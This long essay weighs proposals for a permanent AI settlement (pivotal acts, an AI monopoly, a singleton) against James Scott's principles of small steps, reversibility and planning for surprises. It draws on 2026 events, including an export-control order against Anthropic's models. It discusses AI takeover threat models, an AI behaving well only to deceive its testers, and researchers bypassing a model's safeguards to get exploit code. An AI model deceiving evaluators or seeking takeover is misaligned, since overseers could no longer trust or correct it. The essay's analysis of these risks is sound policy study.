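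Nyerere toured some of the new villages in early 1975 and saw houses strung out for miles along a road. He admitted that officials had moved some people to places without water or enough farmland, but he did not call off the campaign. Millions of people were already in the villages, and officials had burned many of the old houses to keep people from returning. If the government had paused after moving the first 100,000 people, it could have discovered the same faults with far less harm.

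No rival was forcing Tanzania to hurry, however. Advocates of a permanent AI settlement doubt that small steps can work, mainly because they believe rivals do impose a deadline.

### Why Yudkowsky thinks no safe step is strong enough

The most direct argument against small steps is in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. He starts from the claim that an AI above some level of ability would kill everyone if its makers had failed to give it the right goals. People usually solve hard problems by failing and trying again. Yudkowsky thinks they could solve this one if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but that they would not survive the first serious failure. If he is right, running one AI system could be a small undertaking by every ordinary measure and still not be a small step, because nothing would limit the damage.

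He also expects rivals to catch up within about two years, so the leader's caution is not enough. Someone has to stop all the others, including those who refuse to stop.

Yudkowsky thinks no weak AI could stop every rival. Human ingenuity isn't enough to do it, he argues, because people's opponents are about as capable as they are. The task therefore requires an AI that can do things its makers could not work out for themselves, and such a system is safe only if they have designed it correctly. He compares it to a nuclear core that would melt down without constant control.

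Under Yudkowsky's final premise, pausing to observe loses most of its benefit. Developers can learn a good deal from weaker systems, but some problems appear only in stronger ones. For example, an AI must be fairly capable before it can behave well merely to deceive the people testing it. Developers also couldn't rehearse the act itself, because people would notice a thousand failed attempts at burning the world's GPUs. Yudkowsky concludes that there are no "pivotal weak acts".

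If every premise holds, Scott's rule fails where the stakes are highest, because small steps achieve too little and nobody can safely practise the large one. But the argument concerns what one group can do with one AI, and it treats everyone else's opposition as fixed, when political opposition can change. A reader of an earlier essay on pivotal acts described a trade-off in which a group with more political support can manage with a less powerful AI. The argument also leaves open whether several weak measures could together do what no single one can.

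### How much partial measures help

An example with invented numbers shows when partial measures are worthwhile. Ten projects are developing dangerous AI, and each independently has a 5 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that all ten get through a year safely is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 40 percent. Stopping five projects cuts it to about 23 percent, and stopping nine cuts it to 5 percent.

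| Projects still running | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years | Time until the risk reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 99% | 1.4 years |
| 5 | 23% | 92% | 2.7 years |
| 1 | 5% | 40% | 13.5 years |

Measures short of stopping every project would still reduce the risk. Safety rules that halved the risk from each of the ten projects would lower the total yearly risk to 22 percent, about the same as closing five. A government could introduce such rules, watch the results and then decide whether to go further.

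The benefit could disappear if the remaining projects sped up. They might gain customers, staff and chips from the closed ones and take more risks to win the larger prize. But after five closures, the yearly risk from each remaining project would have to rise from 5 percent to almost 10 percent before the world was worse off. If closures eased the competition, the risk per project might fall.

The ten-year column gives more support to Yudkowsky. Closing half the projects makes little difference over a decade, and if the remaining projects are certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, partial measures only delay it. The value of that delay depends on what people learn in the meantime. The figures also assume that the projects fail independently. If all ten relied on the same flawed method and would fail together, the joint risk would be only 5 percent to begin with, and closing nine would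 not reduce it.

The disagreement is therefore partly about how the danger is distributed. If many systems each carry a modest risk, every restriction helps a little. But if almost all the danger comes when a developer first builds a system above a certain level of ability, restrictions help only by postponing that moment or making it more likely to go well.

### Critch's alternative: many actors instead of one

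In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch examines an argument he had heard from dozens of people. AGI could cause human extinction, and if the first group to build a safe one lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. The first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware. Critch accepts the premises, although he would ask what the world, rather than one group, allows. He rejects the conclusion because the group does not have to stop the other projects itself. On the way to AGI, it would probably develop surprising capabilities that it could demonstrate to influential outsiders, who could then help bring in regulation.

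Critch also thinks that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone carries it out. A company with such a plan has to recruit people who will tolerate an attack on the rest of the industry. Other institutions will avoid working with it, and its own employees will start to suspect one another. As people leave, competitors will hear of the plan, fear for their property and physical safety, and rush to develop AGI first. In the ten-project example, the remaining projects would speed up before anyone had stopped any of them.

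He believes humanity should have ways to disable hardware quickly in an emergency, such as electromagnetic pulse devices, as long as AI companies are not the ones planning to build them.

In his sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that there are no weak pivotal acts, and he takes this as a reason not to seek the whole change from a single actor. He imagines an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of pulse emitters can shut down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but what he calls a pivotal process if various states and companies each designed, built or installed a part. A process can proceed piecemeal and causes less alarm. Critch concedes that it would involve a great many coordination problems, and he does not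 predict that humanity will solve them.

Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because it was vaguer. He asked who would run the emitters and monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. Another reader wondered what the system would do if it detected a rogue AI in China or Russia, and how often it would fire by mistake. A third argued that any software able to recognize a rogue AI would be so complex that a very capable AI could hack it.

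In the comments on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, John Wentworth, another AI researcher, objected that Critch had listed the difficulties of acting alone but had not shown that they were worse than those of getting all the major governments to carry out an effective act together. Critch answered that Wentworth was still judging the act apart from the intention behind it. He argued that no team can perform a pivotal act without first spending years as an organization that plans one.

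Yudkowsky is right that a finished immune system would be an enormous power, whoever built it. Dividing the work among many actors does not guarantee small steps, since a hundred governments could install emitters in the same month without learning anything. But it does make them possible. One country could install a few emitters, count the false alarms for two years and publish the results before its neighbors decided whether to follow. A single actor relying on surprise could not run such a public trial.

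One critic of the idea of a pivotal act said that engineers make a nuclear power plant safe mainly through many layers of protection, each of which keeps some failures from spreading, and only rarely through one heroic intervention. A defender of the idea replied that people who rely on a general rule about complex systems get no warning when an exception comes along, and that AGI may be one. This is a fair reason not to rely on the rule alone, but it is not evidence that AGI is an exception.

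### Which of the three proposals can proceed in steps?

An AI monopoly is the easiest of these proposals to introduce by degrees. Governments could first require companies to report large training runs, then require licenses for those runs, then limit their size, and finally move the most advanced work into a shared facility. After each stage they could check for evasion and unexpected harm. MAGIC's own research would follow a similar plan, with its scientists building more capable systems only after proving the existing ones safe.

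One drawback of phasing in a monopoly is that a company that expects a limit next year has a reason to finish its biggest training run this year. Governments could also follow Scott's rule up to the last step and still find that step hard to evaluate. While several projects exist, people can compare them and notice that one has worse methods or weaker safeguards. Once only the monopoly is left, they can't make that comparison, even though all the remaining risk then depends on a single project.

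A singleton could also form gradually. States might pool their powers in a single agency, treaty by treaty over several decades, and judge the effects of each transfer before agreeing to another. But under Bostrom's definition, a singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, so one of these transfers would have to give the agency that ability. People may not recognize that transfer when they make it, because it might look as modest as the ones before, perhaps a joint inspection force or control over the supply of chips. After that, the small-step method would no longer work, because nobody outside the agency could correct a mistake against its will.

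A pivotal act of the usual kind can't be carried out in small steps, because it depends on surprise and completeness. If a team destroyed a tenth of the world's GPUs and then waited to see the result, the owners of the rest would hide or defend them, and a government might well seize the team's AI. The team could prepare in small steps by testing weaker systems, but if Yudkowsky is right, the tests would miss some of the problems that matter most.

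The verdict does not apply to every act that meets Yudkowsky's definition of a pivotal act. In one of his examples, an AI copies the brains of fifty researchers. The operators could copy one volunteer first, check that the copy was sane and content, and only then decide about the other forty-nine. The copying could be pivotal without being one large step, because it does not require overpowering rivals who would fight back.

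### When small steps add up to a trap

Small steps can themselves be dangerous. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their societies to AI without any sudden takeover, as companies and governments hand over one task after another, often for sensible reasons. Economies and states have served human interests partly because they needed human workers, and people would lose this leverage as AI took over the work. Voting and consumer choice would also become weaker. Losing influence in one area would reduce people's influence in others, since those with economic power can influence culture and politics. The overall loss could be effectively irreversible.

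Observers might miss this because each step is small. If each one removes 1 percent of the influence that people still have, no single step will cause much alarm, but people will have 37 percent of their original influence after 100 steps and 5 percent after 300. Someone who compares each step only with the one before will never find an obvious place to stop. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the same difficulty in armed forces, where people might give up their authority before anyone detects the decline. Kulveit and colleagues propose several research priorities, including finding the tipping points beyond which human influence is critically compromised.

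According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a severe loss of influence amounts to permanent disempowerment only if people have permanently lost every realistic means of recovering that influence. A parliament could keep all its legal authority after losing any real ability to use it, so formal powers alone do not determine whether disempowerment is permanent.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that societies would slide into this condition without resisting. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as strikes and political backlash. For example, English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters demanded protective rules on AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects the United States, the European Union and China to follow different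 paths, which would make a single worldwide outcome less likely.

Jedlička's cases are better evidence that people will resist than that they will succeed. He says the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. He also emphasizes that early choices become hard to reverse once organizations have invested in them, as when an act of Parliament settled the dispute between Britain's railway gauges in 1846.

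In the gradual disempowerment scenario, nobody stands back to observe between steps, so it does not refute Scott's rule. It does show that for a pause to be useful, observers have to compare the present with a fixed starting point, not just look at the latest change, and someone must have the authority to call a halt. Companies in a competitive market lack that authority, since one that pauses alone may lose its customers. An advocate of a permanent settlement could reasonably reply that the power to pause has to come first, and that creating it may take one large step.

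The same kind of drift could affect a monopoly that governments introduced gradually. Each lower limit on computation and each new inspection power might add little to the last, but together they could give one body more control than the member states would have accepted in a vote at the start.

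## Favor reversibility: what a permanent settlement gives up, and what refusing one risks

If a body gradually gains more power than its members meant to give it, the harm is limited as long as they can take the power back. Scott's rule of reversibility tells planners to prefer measures they can easily undo. In a note, he says that for people who do not oppose capital punishment on other grounds, this rule is the strongest argument against it. A court that learns of its mistake can do nothing for someone who has been executed, but it can release a prisoner, even though it cannot give back the years already served.

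### The parts of reversibility

Undoing a measure takes money, time and someone with the power to do it, and how much of the earlier state will return is uncertain. A city that stops its trams but keeps the rails can run the trams again within weeks. If it has sold the land under the rails, restoring the service may take decades and a lot of money. The council can vote to bring the trams back, but passengers can only ask it to. Even if the trams return, some passengers will have bought cars and will never ride them again.

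The people with the power to undo a measure often have reason to keep it, either because they created it and would have to admit a mistake or because they benefit from it. It therefore matters whether the measure continues or lapses if they do nothing. A proposal in War on the Rocks, an online journal on security policy, would make government restrictions on an AI model lapse whenever officials missed their deadlines.

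Restoring the earlier state can be the hardest part of reversing a policy. In 1991 Scott attended a congress in Moscow where most of the agricultural specialists wanted to break up the collective farms. Nearly all of them despaired over what three generations of collectivization had done to farmers' skills and initiative. A woman from Novosibirsk scolded them, asking how they thought rural people had survived sixty years of collectivization without using their wits. The state could return the land by decree but not the lost knowledge, and even the experts disagreed about how much was gone.

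A legal right to undo something is also different from the practical ability to do so. A country may still have the right to leave a treaty after it has lost the industry it would need to manage alone. People can also often undo a plan without having the right to. Many Tanzanian villagers fled their new settlements without permission, and the workers who built Brasília stayed when they were supposed to go home. Scott credits both groups with undoing part of the planners' work, and he thinks Soviet farmers' grudging labor did as much to end collective farming as politics in Moscow did. This unofficial reversal works because the state needs people's cooperation, and a regime with machines to work and fight for it would no longer need that cooperation.

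### An order that lasted less than three weeks

A recent dispute over AI shows that these parts do not always occur together. On June 9, 2026, the American AI company Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, to defend computer systems. On June 12 the US Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone within hours. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

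The government acted on disputed facts. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, called the result a working cyberweapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that every model it tested, including several weaker ones, could write the same code.

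The department reversed the order quickly. On June 26 it let a small group of network defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, but Fortune (2026) reported that its letter did not mention any change for Fable 5. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was back the next day. The department had imposed the order with an "is informed" letter, which officials can use to place a license requirement on a single company immediately and without public consultation. They can also withdraw the requirement by letter.

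It was also fairly easy to undo, because Anthropic still had its staff, its servers and the models' weights, the billions of numbers that make up a model. If the government had made it delete the weights, the company would have had to train the models again. But Rozenshtein warned that the order's controls on the weights could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

The department that issued the order also had the power to lift it, and the practical way out was to bargain with that department. Opponents had a respectable legal case. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, describes the order's legal backing as novel and uncertain, since someone who sends a question to a model and reads the reply never receives the model itself. The department had also relied on a rule about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, but applied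 its order to foreigners from every country. The letter was secret until Bloomberg published it on June 16, and another company sued on June 23. The department dropped the controls a week later, after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

Outside pressure probably helped bring about the reversal. Rozenshtein wrote during the dispute that the government wanted a quick resolution, because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, concluded from the reversal that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere.

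Not everything went back to how it was before. Anthropic added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also more often blocks harmless requests during ordinary programming. A set of US organizations regained access to Mythos 5 while the company was still negotiating access for others. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models, a share of its computing power and staff for joint research. Some of these changes may be improvements, and people who have learned from a mistake do not always want to restore exactly what they had before.

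The ban was easy to reverse, but the government's new influence over other companies' releases has been much harder to remove. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce". On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and the news site Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every developer and made a "voluntary" scheme for reviewing new models voluntary in name only. The administration reportedly completed that scheme in August but did not publish it. When Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, examined it for the legal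 site Lawfare in October, it was still unclear which models it covered.

### Corrections that come from outside

Anthropic and its users could look to rival products, a court and a press that published the secret letter. Bostrom gives a similar list for whole countries in his essay on singletons. If a state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, competitors may overtake it, other states may invade or intervene, and some of its people may emigrate. Technology and science from abroad may eventually filter in, and more flourishing societies may inspire its citizens to reform or overthrow the government.

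None of these protections would work under a bad singleton, because each requires a place outside the singleton's control. A useful invention could come only from within, where the singleton could suppress it, and people would have no existing example of a better system to compare with their own. Bostrom writes that "all the eggs are in one basket", so if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilization does too.

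As a partial remedy, he also suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies and regions within its borders. People could then move between them, and one region could copy another's successes. This would help with most ordinary mistakes, but not if the central agency itself became the problem, since it could abolish the variety it had allowed.

Only the singleton itself would therefore have the power to undo it. Forethought accepts that even a world dictator could later give up power or reflect at length on how to use it. But it considers such reflection less likely under a dictatorship, because moral progress often depends on people having to defend their views against others, and a dictator need never hear an opposing argument. People who seek that much power are also more likely than most to be narcissistic or sadistic. Better rulers could also think it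 reckless not to make their own values permanent if they feared that fascists might one day take over. The right to step down would do little to make a settlement reversible if both the worst and the most conscientious rulers had reasons not to use it.

A democratic world republic would do better, since its citizens could vote the government out, but elections would protect them only as long as those in charge respected the results.

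An AI monopoly would leave more of Bostrom's corrections in place. Its member states would remain independent and could still compete over taxes, schools and most technology. But for advanced AI, they would have no outside example to compare with. If the monopoly were too cautious and withheld useful medicines for thirty years, people would have no freer country to show them what they were missing.

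Outside alternatives can help expose a bad restriction, but they also weaken a good one. The availability of similar models elsewhere made it easier to see that the June order might achieve little, but if those models had been truly dangerous, it would also have made the order useless. Advocates of a monopoly or a singleton want to eliminate such alternatives so that dangerous AI cannot escape control, but those alternatives would also provide the evidence if the controls were a mistake. Advocates could keep some of that evidence by letting outsiders inspect and criticize the project without building rival systems, although these critics would learn less than competitors who can try something else.

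### Who could release the "unlock"?

In Yudkowsky's example of using tiny machines to melt the world's AI chips, the ban would last until someone released the "unlock". He does not expect the owners of the big AI companies or their governments to agree knowingly to this. The actors he could imagine were a sealed-off team within a company, or a company in an emergency pact with a small state such as Singapore. The obvious holders of the unlock would then be a few unelected people who had just destroyed other people's property around the world.

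The team might be able to lift the ban just by instructing the machines. Nobody else could lift it, whatever a court or parliament decided. If a government seized the team's AI, it would gain that power too, and could let its own companies build AI while the machines kept stopping everyone else's. Other countries would have reason to expect this and to fight over who held that power.

The team could instead build a test into the machines, so that they shut down once people showed they could make AI safely. This would protect the key from thieves and from the team's own ambitions. But no one could correct a badly written test, so the ban would end early if the test was too easy and become permanent by accident if it was impossible to pass.

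Whoever made the decision would also need evidence. While the ban lasted, researchers could work on theory and small models but could not study the larger systems they would later have to trust. The team might exempt its own laboratory, but then a very small group would have a monopoly on AI.

Lifting the ban would not restore the earlier state either. Manufacturers would have to replace years of production. People would remember that a secret team had destroyed the world's AI chips, so governments would probably guard the new ones as military assets. Disabling the chips without destroying them would leave more of the parts to reassemble.

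Even Yudkowsky's gentler example, copying researchers' brains, is hard to take back. If a copy is a person, deleting it may be killing someone.

### Can a monopoly end without a new race?

The members of an AI monopoly could write a right of dissolution into their treaty, but using it would be harder. If twelve states had run a joint project for fifteen years and wanted to close it, they would have to decide what to do with the most advanced AI in the world. If each state took a copy, the twelve would resume racing each other with much more advanced AI than they had when they stopped. If they deleted the system, thousands of people would still know how to rebuild it, and each government would suspect that another had kept a secret copy. Giving the system to one member would create the dominant power that the others joined the project to prevent.

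Advance notice doesn't solve this, because every member would start preparing for what follows the monopoly. A state that regretted the monopoly might still vote to keep it because it feared the transition more than the institution. Members would keep the legal right to dissolve the monopoly but be too afraid to use it.

The members have a better chance if they loosen the monopoly in stages. They could keep the inspectors, the reporting rules and the chip tracking but give up the exclusive right to build. For example, they might license a second project under the same safety rules, and license a third only if that went well. The members could then still check on one another as the monopoly ended, which they couldn't do if the treaty simply expired.

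They also need someone able to run the second project. Under the MAGIC plan, neither outside developers nor former staff could practise on advanced systems, so after twenty years the knowledge needed to run one might exist only inside the monopoly. The looser project that Forethought has proposed would leave more of this capacity intact if the project closed, because the companies it hired would still have their own teams, equipment and working habits.

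How hard a monopoly is to reverse therefore depends on details that its founders can choose. They have much more choice than people who carry out a pivotal act, who need surprise, or the founders of a singleton, who by definition give it the power to refuse reversal.

### What an open choice is worth

Economists can calculate the value of keeping a choice open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, examined the development of wild land when nobody yet knows how much people will value it undeveloped. A government that preserves a valley this year can still build a dam next year, but once it has flooded the valley, it can no longer choose preservation. When the government may learn more in the meantime, a simple comparison of average benefits understates the value of preservation.

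The extra amount is called quasi-option value. The OECD describes it as the value of the information that people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the future is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and waiting could reduce the uncertainty. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so even a planner who cares only about average outcomes should take it into account.

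The idea applies to business investment as well as to nature. A firm may do well to wait before it buys equipment that it could not put to any other use. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how the idea relates to Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's work on such investment.

Suppose a permanent AI settlement would be worth 100 if it turned out to be right and 0 if wrong, and that it has a 60 percent chance of being right. On average, it is worth 60. These numbers are invented, and the units could be anything people want more of.

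The alternative is a reversible arrangement, perhaps a temporary ban, that reduces the value of the outcome by 10. While it lasts, people may find out whether the permanent settlement would be right. If they do, they adopt it in the 60 percent of cases where it is right and get 100. In the other 40 percent, they choose something else, worth 50. If they are sure to find out, they get an average of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50, or 80. If they learn nothing, they adopt the settlement anyway and get 60 on average. If *q* is the chance that they find out in time, the average is 60 + 20*q*, before subtracting the 10.

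Waiting can also be dangerous. Let *h* be the chance that a catastrophe, worth 0, strikes before people make their final choice. The value of the reversible arrangement is then

(1 − *h*)(60 + 20*q*) − 10.

| Chance of learning in time (*q*) | No danger | *h* = 5% | *h* = 10% | *h* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70 | 66 | 62 | 54 |
| 75% | 65 | 61.3 | 57.5 | 50 |
| 50% | 60 | 56.5 | 53 | 46 |
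| 25% | 55 | 51.8 | 48.5 | 42 |

The reversible arrangement is better wherever the figure is above 60. If people are sure to learn the truth, it is better as long as the danger is below 12.5 percent. If they have a three-in-four chance of learning it, the danger must be below about 6.7 percent. If the chance is one in two, the reversible arrangement only ties with the permanent settlement even when there is no danger, because the information adds 10 on average and reversibility subtracts 10.

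The result depends on how confident people are at the start. If the settlement were 90 percent likely to be right, adopting it at once would be worth 90. Waiting would be worth only 85, assuming that people were certain to learn and that the wait carried no danger. The two options are equal at 80 percent, so anyone more confident than that should settle now. Scott's history is most relevant here, because the planners he studied were usually sure of themselves and usually wrong. An advocate who claims to be 90 percent sure should have a good explanation of why this plan is different.

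The result also depends on how bad a wrong settlement would be. If people could live decently under it and it were worth 30 instead of 0, settling at once would be worth 72, and waiting could not do better. But a wrong settlement could be worse than extinction. Forethought mentions a dictator who tortures enemies for entertainment. If the wrong settlement were worth −100, settling at once would be worth only 20. The reversible arrangement would then be better, if learning were certain, unless the danger exceeded 62.5 percent.

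Finally, the example assumes that people can create the permanent settlement safely. Bostrom warns that trying to create a singleton by force, against opponents with significant powers, would carry risks. If setting up the settlement had a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, its value would fall to 57. If waiting were certain to show whether the settlement was right, the limit for danger while waiting would rise only from 12.5 to about 13 percent, because people who found that it was right would still run the same risk when they created it.

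### Extinction is irreversible too

The best reply to this argument is that human extinction and an AI takeover are also irreversible. If refusing a permanent settlement makes either more likely, then refusing also risks irreversible harm. Applying Scott's rule only to the settlement would leave out that risk, and Scott allows exceptions when catastrophe seems imminent.

Bostrom adds other losses that a divided world might never recover from. Without a singleton, rival groups could race to colonize space and use up resources that everyone might have shared. Evolutionary pressure could push civilization in a direction nobody wants. One state could gain a decisive lead in technology and form a singleton on its own terms, whereas one created earlier by agreement might have shared the benefits more equally. He points out that trying to prevent a singleton can also require sacrifices and carry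 risks in some situations.

A balance of power might not keep the future open either. Forethought describes a world in which territory is much easier to defend than to conquer. Nobody in that world rules everyone else, but whoever holds resources when defense gains this advantage could keep them indefinitely. For example, if star systems were easy enough to defend, the owners under the first division of space could keep their shares for as long as they wanted.

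Forethought also questions treating extinction as different in kind from other bad outcomes. It thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilization. After an AI takeover, the AI systems would probably build one themselves. Calling a takeover bad for the long run therefore means judging that an AI civilization would be worse than a human one. Forethought sees no strong reason to make that judgment while refusing to compare different human futures. A permanent mistake by a human government and an AI takeover should be judged on the same scale, though most people would judge the takeover to be worse.

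Advocates of a ban would compare building superintelligence to damming Arrow and Fisher's valley, since people could build it later if they hold back now but might have no way to stop it afterwards. On this view, the value of waiting supports strict controls on AI but not permanent ones, because permanent controls would also give up the later choice. A strict ban that people can lift keeps both possibilities open.

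A strict measure doesn't have to be permanent. The June 2026 order made two models unavailable worldwide within hours, and the government was still able to lift it. Advocates of permanence can answer that the order involved one government and one cooperative company, while a worldwide ban has to hold against states and companies that want to escape it. If those states and companies know the ban may end, they may prepare in secret or campaign to end it early. In the example's terms, these advocates believe that any arrangement weak enough to reverse leaves *h* too high.

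The comparison then depends on how fast people learn and how dangerous it is to wait. If people will know the answer by a certain date, they can wait about 13 years before the total danger reaches the 12.5 percent limit when the danger is 1 percent a year, but only about two and a half years when it is 5 percent. If nobody knows when the answer will come, the chance that the catastrophe comes first stays below 12.5 percent only if people are more than seven times as likely to find the answer in any given year as to suffer the catastrophe. They therefore need a yearly chance of success above 7 percent when the danger is 1 percent a year, and above 35 percent when it is 5 percent. Both calculations favor the reversible arrangement, because they assume that people are sure to learn if they survive long enough and that the loss from running the arrangement stays at 10 however long they wait.

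Learning and danger may also be hard to separate. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information about development would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. Some knowledge about AI could likewise arrive without building more powerful systems, through mathematics, experiments on small models and study of existing systems. But if researchers can learn how a more powerful system behaves only by building it, a strict ban lowers the danger but also slows the learning.

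A reversible monopoly is one way to manage this, since a single careful project could experiment while others held back. People would also learn how a monopoly treats its members once it has power, which they could not learn by waiting without one. Its founders would need to find that out while they could still close it.

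## Plan on surprises: would the settlement survive being wrong about AI?

If the founders of a monopoly can still shut it down, they have some protection against mistakes, but only after they have noticed a mistake and agreed to act. Scott's rule to plan on surprises applies earlier, when people are choosing between plans. It favors the plan that would still work tolerably well if something happened that nobody had foreseen.

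### Surprises and listed risks

Scott's rule to plan on surprises is closer to advice to save money than advice to buy insurance. If a family insures its house against fire, flood and burglary, none of those policies will pay out when the town's main employer closes. Savings would help then, and they would also help after a burglary. A planner who keeps adding items to a list of risks is like a family buying more insurance.

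The planners Scott describes worked on such a large scale that they could not correct many of their errors when events outside their models intervened. Scott adds that nobody could have predicted the results of such schemes even if the theories behind them had been correct. He quotes the economist Stephen Marglin, who wrote that if people can be sure only of surprises, no amount of planning can deal with what the future brings. Taken literally, this is an argument against all planning, but Scott's examples, such as land that can grow any of several crops, support the weaker claim that some plans cope with surprises much better than others.

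One of Scott's notes describes a railway plan that worked badly in wartime. French engineers had laid out the main lines as a star with Paris at its center. In the war of 1870–71, the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke could move troops to the front on six separate lines, while French soldiers had to leave their trains at Strasbourg or Metz, two cities separated by the Vosges mountains. When the Prussians surrounded Paris, the network lost its hub. After the war, the French high command insisted on more lines that ran across the country. Such lines would also have helped during a flood or a strike in the capital, whether or not anyone had foreseen either one.

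Leaving room for surprises usually means giving something up. Scott accepts that mixed forests and fields may yield less in the short run than those planted with a single species, and that a simplified system can be fairly stable if the challenges it faces are modest and predictable. A permanent AI settlement could therefore manage with little room for surprises if its founders could predict the features of AI that their plan depends on.

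### What each proposal takes for granted

An AI monopoly such as MAGIC depends on the belief that dangerous AI needs large and visible amounts of computing power, because its inspectors would count chips and arithmetic operations. If a dangerous system could run on ordinary office computers, the inspectors would miss it.

One team could carry out a pivotal act only if it were far enough ahead to overpower everyone else. Such an act is also easier to imagine if AI ability arrives in one jump, because a gradual rise would give rivals and governments time to see what the team was building and prepare.

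States could form a singleton by treaty without either of these conditions, but a singleton that grew out of one agency's technological lead would still need that lead. Bostrom also considers developments that have little to do with AI, and says that wider use of cryptography could make it harder to form a singleton that relies on strong central control, while better surveillance could make it easier.

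The more such beliefs a plan needs to be true, the less likely it is to work, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. If a plan works only if three independent beliefs are all true, and each has an 80 percent chance of being true, the plan has about a 51 percent chance of working. A plan that needs any two of the three has about a 90 percent chance. A permanent plan also needs its beliefs to stay true. If each of the three had a 5 percent chance per year of becoming false, the chance that all three would stay true for ten years would be about 21 percent.

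### How these beliefs have fared

The belief about computing is still a good guide to who can build the most advanced model. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reviewed the year's evidence for the careers organization 80,000 Hours. He thinks Anthropic's Mythos was a big advance mainly because of its size, rumored to be about five times that of the company's previous large models. He also infers from Anthropic's documents that the company considers computing power much more important to its research than staff. A newcomer trying to take the lead would therefore need a large data center, which would be hard to hide.

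Computing power is a poorer guide to who can do harm a few months later. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the best of these open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months. It also describes an experiment in which the model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. A limit on training would have come too late to prevent this, because the developer had already trained the model.

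Distillation further weakens the link between computing power and ability. A developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, which gives the new model some of the stronger one's ability without repeating all the work that produced it. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) discusses distillation alongside the gap between open and closed models. If a monopoly let outsiders use its model, it could help them build their own.

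The same figures are evidence against the belief in a decisive lead. Among released models, the leader's lead over its nearest rival can be no larger than its lead over the best open model. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced its open model Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's own tests, as the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) reported in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The true gap between open and closed models may be wider. According to *how far behind are open models*, public benchmarks understate it by almost a factor of two.

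The length of the programming tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a professional, has been doubling about every four months. If an AI developer is four months behind the leader, its models can therefore complete tasks about half as long as the leader's can, and if it is eight months behind, about a quarter as long. A lead of this size is a big commercial advantage, but hardly enough to overpower the world.

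No lead in AI is decisive today, but a small one could become decisive if AI began to speed up AI research. If the leader's research became ten times as fast while everyone else's stayed the same, the leader would make more than three years' worth of progress in four months. Wiblin thinks the evidence up to July was consistent with this feedback becoming important in 2027 or 2028, but did not establish that it would. One reason for doubt is that automated researchers would still have to wait for chips to run their experiments on.

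AI ability has so far grown neither smoothly nor in a single leap, so a plan that assumed either would have been wrong. An index that combines about 40 benchmarks rose steadily from 2022 to 2024, and has risen two to three times as fast since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Mythos brought six months' worth of progress in three months. Over the next two months, progress returned to its earlier rate, even though Anthropic's staff were using the model in their research. Wiblin expects a similar jump every year or two, whenever companies can afford to train a much larger model.

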